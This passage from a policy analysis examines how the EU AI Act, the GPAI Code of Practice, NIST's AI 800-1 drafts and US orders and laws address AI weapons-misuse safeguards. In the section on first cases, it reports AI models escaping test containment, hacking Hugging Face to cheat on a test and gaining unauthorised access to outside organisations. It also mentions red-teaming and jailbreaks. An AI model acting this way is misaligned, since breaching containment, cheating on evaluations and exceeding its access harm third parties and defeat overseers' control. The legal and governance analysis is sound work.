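The larger criticism can also be answered, because a company's choice of tier can be challenged. The tiers have to be "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and signatories accept that the whole chapter should be read in light of that purpose. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can also argue under Article 55 that the company did not adequately mitigate the risk. A company would have a poor defence if its tier permitted almost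 any help short of a finished weapon.

This reply is legally sound, but it leaves the Office with a lot of work. The Office has no threshold of its own, so it would have to show case by case, largely from the company's own tests, why a particular tier was too lax. This would be easiest when one company was out of line with the rest. If all the leading developers relaxed their tiers together, the Office would lose its most convenient comparison, although the chapter's definition of "state of the art" includes research and governance beyond what the companies already do. The provider's discretion therefore weakens the requirement mostly by making it laborious to enforce, which is a considerable problem for an office as short of staff as Christoph found this one to be.

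The Commission has begun to publish more detailed interpretations of the chapter. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk and offers a checklist. Under one of the measures it covers, a company is presumed to have complied with that measure if, among other conditions, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The presumption applies to that one measure of the Code, not to conformity with the Act. A comparable report on risk tiers would be more useful for weapons safeguards.

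### Who signed, and what refusal changes

Some 26 companies were among the first signatories in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list now has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some small firms on an earlier version of the list, such as Accexible, no longer appear. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's effect on weapons misuse, because many signatories don't make models large enough for the safety chapter to matter. A better indication is the AI Office's statement, in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code. In July 2026, OpenAI also set out publicly how its safety and security work follows the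 Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025). It said it supported AI safety but objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. On weapons misuse, xAI is in the same position as a full signatory. It has to show compliance by other means only for the transparency and copyright duties.

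Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second objection has some basis. For example, Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to give some of them free access to models after release. However, the Code cannot expand the duty set by the Act, and a company that thinks a measure goes too far can decline to sign and justify a different measure. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list of signatories either.

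A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duty but must show for itself that its measures are adequate. The most obvious way is to compare them with the Code's and explain any differences, so the Code can become a benchmark even for a company that rejected it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations around the world.

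A company that refuses to sign also loses goodwill. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission had announced signatories would benefit from increased trust, and that companies expected signing to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign, and the Act still lets it prove compliance in its own way, so the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies that refuse can still sign later, because there is no deadline.

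### How far harmonised standards have come

No harmonised standard yet covers the duties in Article 55, so no provider can claim a presumption of conformity for its weapons safeguards. European standards bodies are working on standards for the AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21, but the Commission describes them as a path to compliance for providers of high-risk systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk. That work is also late, and the Omnibus gives the delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

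A standard for weapons misuse would be harder to write than one for toys. A toy standard can specify a force and a test for whether a part comes loose, but researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's contribution to a biological attack, and models change faster than standards committees usually work. Standards are likelier to start with the security of model weights, where they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity.

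Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this means the first standard to appear would end their right to rely on the Code for everything, including biological testing, even if that standard covered only weight security. The next sentence of the article limits the presumption of conformity to the duties that a standard covers. It would make sense to limit the replacement of the Code in the same way, so that providers could keep using it for whatever the standard left out.

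## The European Commission's enforcement powers and their first uses

The duties in Article 55 applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, which alone may supervise providers of general-purpose models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes the gap as an adjustment period for companies. Companies needed some time to adjust because the Code of Practice had come out only three weeks before the duties began. The Commission also used the year to build the structures and skills it needed for enforcement. The regulation on how to run model evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

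The duties were binding throughout that year. A provider that released a new model with systemic risk in autumn 2025 without evaluating it was breaking the law, even though the Commission could not fine it at the time. It is less clear whether the Commission could now fine that conduct. A failure that continued after August 2026 would be much easier to fine.

### Information, access and orders

The Commission's mildest formal power is to ask for documents. It may request the records a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance (*Article 91*, reproduced on the website RGPD). The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it shows why it needs the information. The AI Office already receives a model report from each signatory to the Code, so a request about weapons misuse would be most useful for obtaining the material behind that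 report, such as raw test results or a log of successful jailbreaks.

A company has to answer the Commission's requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine. For example, the Office might ask how much a model knows about virology. If the company sent only results from the public version, which refuses most of the questions, the answer would be misleading even if every number were accurate.

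The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for doing so. The Office may assess whether a provider is complying if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. For this second ground, the article doesn't require the Office to request documents first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request for access must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

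Refusals and filters hide much of what a model can do, so the kind of access evaluators have matters a great deal for weapons misuse. Article 92 allows access through an API (the interface other programs use to reach a model) or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. According to the law firm CMS, the draft implementing regulation also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure. With the weights, evaluators could train the model to stop refusing and then measure what it can do.

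Article 93 covers what the Commission can make a provider change. The word in the text is "request", but a provider that ignores one can be liable to a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the representatives of non-EU providers;
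- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item does not cover Article 55, so if the Office learned from a company's documents that it had no output filter for biology, it could not use that item to demand one. It would have to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. Oddly, the text sets no such condition for withdrawing the model, a far harsher measure. The principle of proportionality would make it difficult for the Commission to exploit this, since a court would ask why it had not tried something milder. The Commission can also fine a company for breaching Article 55 without having evaluated its model.

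Withdrawal has practical limits too. A company that serves its model from its own computers can cut off European customers, but people elsewhere could still use the model, and a pathogen released abroad can reach Europe. If the developer has published the weights, recalling them will do little about copies people have already downloaded.

The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests access or measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. This could be important for weapons safeguards because a company that offered to filter answers about pathogens could become legally obliged to do so.

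### How large a fine can be

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers on four grounds: infringing the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer an information request properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. If a new jailbreak defeats well-designed safeguards, the provider may have done neither. A provider that knew for months about a working jailbreak for nerve-agent questions and did not fix it would have a much weaker defence.

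The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% would be only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 5% of its turnover. Below a turnover of €500 million, where the two limits are equal, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. This makes sense for weapons misuse, because a small developer's model may be as dangerous as a large one's.

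The consolidated text of Article 101 applies the same cap to all four grounds, so a company cannot count on a lower maximum fine for hiding a bad test result than for having inadequate safeguards. Christoph gave a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access, but the consolidated text has no such tier. As Christoph notes, the Article 101 cap is below those in the Digital Services Act (6%) and the General Data Protection Regulation (4%).

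These figures are maximums, and an actual fine could be much smaller. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and keep the amount proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 sets no fixed discount for signing the Code and doesn't state that commitments must lower the fine, although that is the natural reading. A signatory that followed the Code but misjudged a risk could reasonably expect leniency, unlike one that skipped its biological testing. In the latter case, the company's records under the Code might also help to prove that it knew what it was neglecting.

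Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company and hear the company's reply. The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Dialogue before formal powers

The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, and it may turn to its formal powers where these talks are not sufficient. The talks are separate from the structured dialogues in Articles 92 and 93. The Office had been holding the technical dialogues since 2025, when it had no power to compel anyone, and in an FAQ about the August 2026 change it said that they would continue and perhaps intensify.

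It makes sense to start with informal talks because methods for testing biological risk are still changing, and a company's engineers will probably explain an awkward result more freely in a technical meeting than in a letter drafted by lawyers. A company can also fix a weak filter within days, whereas a case leading to a fine could take years. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the talks achieve anything. Christoph warned that if structured dialogues produced only vague assurances, companies would conclude that the Office was unwilling to confront them. The same could happen with informal talks.

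Christoph suggested the Digital Services Act as a guide to what might follow. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's risk duties taking effect in 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. The Commission had more people for that work, and they had experience from competition cases.

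### Whether the Office has the staff

The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when the powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By late September it had about 40, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The investigation also found that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

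Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describes the EU's rules as perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, meaning AI programs that act outside their developers' control. She and Voss could both be right if the rules are adequate but there are too few people to enforce them.

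The shortage probably affects some powers much more than others. Forty people can read the replies from a handful of leading developers and notice when one of them is doing far less than the rest. Running their own biological tests on every major release would be much harder, because each would take weeks of work by specialists whom the companies also want to hire. The Office can bring in outside experts, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought their advice on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. But Christoph found that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models was even smaller than the Office's own staff, so for now the Office will have to rely heavily on the companies' own tests.

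### The first cases

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August 2026. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had sent information requests to some developers of the "most advanced" models, though she did not name them. Other developers received none because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

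By then, two incidents had made containment urgent. In July, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a closed test environment. According to Stan, they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

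In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over these events. Each had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* later confirmed the requests and reported that the Office had asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Members of the scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

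On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open within the month or slip to January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or found either company in breach of the Act.

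### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this kind of activity. He argued that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put such an agent into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase most naturally describes a trial the developer planned.

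A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument about the exclusion's purpose, but a weaker one about its text. The legislature presumably wanted to leave researchers alone while their work affected nobody else, and that reason no longer applies once an agent is inside another company's systems. But the exclusion depends on what the company was doing and when, and does not mention effects, so the Commission is in effect asking for an exception that the legislature did not write. For a model that was truly unreleased, Scannell seems to have the stronger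 argument.

The Commission would have a stronger case if a model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, because the exclusion covers only work before that point. Euronews reported that the incidents preceded the models' arrival on the EU market, but Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship, so the release dates seem worth checking. The people who spoke to Bloomberg also said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would fit the reference in Article 55 to risks from a model's "development", but the same exclusion is an obstacle if the model was unreleased. If the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

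The answer will matter for weapons too. On Scannell's reading, a developer could keep an unreleased model with serious biological capabilities on poorly protected computers, and the Commission could do nothing about it under the Act until its release. The official's reading would let the Commission act if thieves took the weights and the theft then affected the EU market, but only after the weights were gone. Even on this reading, the Commission has said it will not enforce the Act while testing is still contained.

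### No known action on CBRN safeguards

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic concern containment and hacking. In both, a model attacked outside systems during a test, without a malicious user asking it to. A company could be excellent at blocking dangerous requests but run its tests in a poorly contained environment, or the reverse.

The August requests are more relevant to whether someone could misuse a model to make a weapon, because they cover protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen gave more detail about the security questions on 9 October, including one about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The public descriptions of the requests by Virkkunen and the Commission do not mention any question about a company's safeguards against chemical,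 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The AI Office may have raised the subject in its compliance dialogues, which are not public. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, was still discussing the scope of its first projects at its meeting on 23 November. The topics included CBRN risks, cyber risk, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

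## NIST's voluntary guidance and the unfinished AI 800-1 drafts

NIST's January 2025 draft of AI 800-1, which remains unfinished, is the closest American counterpart to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The two texts recommend many of the same measures, but no federal statute backs the American one.

### Why NIST's guidance binds nobody by itself

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, publishes technical guidance. It does not regulate AI companies, so it cannot demand their documents, order them to change a model or fine them.

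A NIST document becomes compulsory only when another rule or a contract requires its use. Federal agencies must apply NIST's catalogue of security controls for computer systems because the law on federal information security requires it, but a private company may ignore the catalogue. A state can also reward companies for following NIST, as Texas does by letting them cite NIST's Generative AI Profile as a legal defence. No comparable federal rule makes NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models compulsory.

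### What the drafts ask of a developer

The first draft of that guidance, NIST AI 800-1, is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up under President Biden. It takes its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The definition's first two examples are making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The American drafts start from these dangers, which the articles of the AI Act never mention.

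The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out seven objectives:

1. identify potential misuse risk;
2. plan to manage it;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the risk of deploying the model;
5. mitigate the risk before deployment;
6. monitor and respond to misuse;
7. disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

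Under each objective are suggested practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of records that would show whether a developer had done so.

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that might help with biological weapons. The developer first looks at similar models already in use and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. It then writes a "threat profile" identifying who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, and which of those tasks the model would make easier. For example, a small group with some laboratory training would have to obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and the model might help a great deal with growing it but hardly at all with obtaining it.

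The developer next estimates how much more likely and severe the harm would be than if the same group used only existing tools. The drafts focus on this difference, the "marginal risk". If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, its marginal risk is small, even if its answers look alarming.

The advice on theft of model weights is among the strictest in the second draft. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the company should develop it only when the risk of theft is sufficiently mitigated. If that risk rises, the company should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

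The developer can start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, for instance by training it further. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to get past the safeguards. If real attackers would have more time or expertise than the red team, the developer should consider making the team's task easier, for example by giving it extra access. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the red team was weaker than real attackers.

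The developer should also have evidence that its safeguards work before relying on them. The first draft recommends that, after release, the developer use automated monitoring for misuse, protect employees who report problems, and promise not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith.

Most of this resembles the EU Code. But a signatory to the Code has to send its assessment to the AI Office, whereas a developer following AI 800-1 can decide who, if anyone, sees its records. The second draft also lets organisations meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk.

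### What changed between the drafts

Neither draft specifies how much help with a weapon is too much. In the first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers define their own risk threshold for each threat profile and release a model only if its risk was within their tolerance, preferably with a margin of safety. The corresponding practice in the second draft no longer includes defining thresholds. Instead, developers choose safeguards that suit the capabilities they expect, and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances".

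A company will find it harder to talk itself out of a threshold it set in advance. Suppose a company has committed in writing not to release a model whose safeguards still let a novice get step-by-step help with a nerve agent. If a red team then gets that help, the company can't release the model without visibly breaking its own rule. A company that has only planned some safeguards can release the model as long as it judges them adequate.

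There is a reasonable case for the looser wording, since both drafts acknowledge that test results are an uncertain guide to real-world harm and a precise threshold could suggest false accuracy. The second draft still recommends that developers record why they consider their safeguards adequate. But an outsider would find it much harder to show that a company had departed from that judgement than that it had crossed a threshold it had set itself.

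The second draft also loosened the advice on red teams. The first draft recommended relying on outside experts who were meaningfully independent of the developer, while the second lists independence as one of several factors to consider. The second draft also drops "deception and obfuscation" from its opening list of misuses, which still includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery.

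In other respects, the second draft is more useful to someone trying to prevent weapons misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists new appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The chemical and biological appendix takes up 16 pages. NIST also added advice for other businesses, such as cloud providers and model-hosting platforms.

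More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST adopted many of its recommendations. NIST's list of changes includes making the guidelines more suitable for developers of open models. NIST probably added the words "if necessary" to the objective on unauthorised access for the same reason, since a company that publishes its model weights doesn't need to protect them from theft.

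Other commenters got less of what they asked for. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft keeps seven objectives in much the same order, with a diagram that places them along the life cycle. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents after deployment. The second draft suggests that members of the public report misuse to the police, incident databases or companies. This is far weaker than the reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act, though voluntary guidance could hardly have gone much further.

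Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, welcomed the first draft of AI 800-1 as an important step towards "voluntary best practices". They supported it as voluntary guidance, so their support is weak evidence of whether the industry would have accepted the same text as law.

### The reporting duty that ended in January 2025

For a little over a year, the federal government had a compulsory rule for developers of the largest models. Executive Order 14110 imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to obtain information.

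Under the order, companies developing dual-use foundation models had to tell the government what training they planned, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. The order could therefore cover a specialised biology model that the AI Act might not cover because the model is not general-purpose.

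The order also gave NIST's voluntary guidance a possible legal effect. One section required the Commerce Department to establish guidelines for red-teaming, and AI 800-1 cites that section as part of its basis. Another section required companies to report to the government how their models performed in tests based on NIST's guidance, though NIST would still have had no power to make anyone follow AI 800-1.

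Even so, the order only required companies to report. If a company's tests showed that its model gave detailed help with a nerve agent, the company could have sent the government the results and released the model the next day without breaching the order. The government would at least have known about the danger and could have pressured the company or prepared for an attack.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order and so ended the reporting duty. The second draft of AI 800-1 had come out five days earlier.

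### No final version by December 2026

The consultation on AI 800-1 continued after the order ended. NIST updated its page on the second draft on 4 February 2025 and kept comments open until 15 March. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a response to the consultation, dated 14 March.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version since then. Its page on the guidelines presents the second draft as the latest. In early December 2026, its list of recent AI announcements included AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4, on practice after deployment, but no final AI 800-1. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026.

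NIST gave no reason in its announcements for leaving AI 800-1 as a draft. The new administration plausibly had little interest in finishing a document that cited its predecessor's order. This change of priorities seems a better explanation than a lack of legal authority, because the second draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force when the order was revoked, and NIST went on collecting comments for almost eight weeks after that. The later documents are mostly about how to measure AI systems, a less contentious subject than how a company should decide whether to release one.

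The newest of them, a draft about measuring uplift, is again related to weapons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on the draft in November 2026, which runs until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, which a September executive order told agencies to use in place of "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) Better uplift studies would help to settle how dangerous a model is. But measurement is only one of AI 800-1's seven objectives, so the new draft cannot replace the advice on theft, safeguards and release.

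### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute that wrote AI 800-1 has since changed its name twice. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would remain within NIST. After the September 2026 order, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

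The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre a leading role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, including those from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. According to NIST, the plan tasked the centre with collaborating with leading American developers. The plan is a policy framework that assigns work to federal agencies but places no duty on those developers.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples omit nuclear and radiological weapons, perhaps because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The centre also works with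 the Departments of Energy and Defense and the intelligence agencies.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested a model before its release. Such testing is potentially a better check than a company's own report, because government scientists can run tests that the company did not choose. But access depends on the company's consent, and the centre, unlike the European Commission, cannot fine a company that refuses. A developer would not break federal law merely by declining to sign an agreement or by releasing a model after a bad result.

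The centre needs no agreement to test an open-weight model. In April 2026, it evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. If such a test found that a model gave serious help with a pathogen, the government could warn laboratories and suppliers, but it could no longer stop anyone from getting the weights.

Government purchasing gives the centre some indirect influence. The centre has agreed, in a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal procurement, to help evaluate AI that the government is considering buying. A company that wants federal customers therefore has a commercial reason to cooperate, though a model can pass a buyer's evaluation even if its public version lacks strong safeguards.

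There are also doubts about the centre's independence. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre tests American models for dangerous capabilities, but its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This gives outsiders a reason to want its test methods and results published, though it doesn't show that any of the results are wrong.

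### The 2026 order on advanced models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

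The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences before others get the model.

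Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but emphasises the extent of the institutions and procedures it creates, including the NSA benchmarks and the review before release. A future government could use these for a compulsory scheme, but it would need legal authority from another source. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised what the order still allows companies to release.

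Some parts of the order have legal force, but they do not apply to AI developers. The Department of Homeland Security must issue binding directives on cyber defence to civilian federal agencies. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and as with the older weapons laws, the criminal penalties are for the attacker rather than the developer.

The order also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered model, so the pre-release review would not apply even if the developer were willing. The centre at NIST could still test the model's biological capabilities, again with the company's agreement.

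It is difficult to judge how demanding the voluntary framework is. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

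Some of the tests are kept secret for good reason, since a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. But the secrecy extends to the rules, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of a public definition of a covered model. It also points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for funding. Outside assessment would make errors easier to catch without publishing the tests, although participation would remain voluntary.

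Technology executives made a further commitment by signing an accord on 29 September, the same day as the order renaming AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation. A moral obligation carries no legal penalty of its own, and the bills in Congress that would impose binding federal duties had not become law by early December.

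## How voluntary promises can acquire legal effect in the United States

Laws on negligence, misleading advertising, contracts and securities apply to AI companies as they do to anyone else, and a voluntary promise or NIST guidance can help determine whether a company is liable under them. Texas has gone further and written a NIST document into a statute.

Suppose a developer announces that it filters its model's answers about dangerous pathogens, then quietly switches the filter off to save computing power. No federal AI statute forbids this. The developer could still face claims from an injured person, a consumer protection agency, a government customer or its own investors, but each would have to prove something different.

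### Negligence

Someone hurt in a biological attack could sue the developer for negligence, which is mostly a matter of state law. The victim would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury.

In deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, a court can treat NIST's draft guidance on misuse or other developers' practices as evidence, but neither is conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet in general use in the industry. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse itself merely by showing that its competitors also had no pathogen filters.

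A company's own policy can also be evidence against it. But many courts do not treat a breach of the policy as negligence in itself, partly because that would make the companies with the strictest policies the easiest to sue.

Causation would be harder to prove. The attacker might have found the same information in a textbook or from another model, so the victim would need evidence, perhaps from chat logs, that this model made the difference. American courts are also reluctant to hold one party responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, although they sometimes do so when the crime was foreseeable, and a developer's own tests might show that it was. A negligence claim for damages also comes only after someone has been hurt, and damages for a mass-casualty attack could exceed everything the company owns.

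### Deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act before anyone is hurt. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It has used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies. Most states have similar laws that their attorneys general enforce.

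This route best fits the case of the switched-off filter, because the developer made a definite factual claim that stopped being true. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. The company might reply that people who use a chatbot for homework don't choose it for its pathogen filter, but a hospital or university might well care about the filter.

The larger difficulty is that the company writes the promise. An agency can check a claim such as "We filter every answer about dangerous pathogens", but a company can instead write "we aim to lead the industry in safety", which makes almost no claim to check. A company can also openly withdraw a promise, which then no longer misleads anyone about what the company will do next. Even when the FTC wins, a first case usually ends in an order to stop the deception, with fines if the company later violates the order.

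### Government contracts

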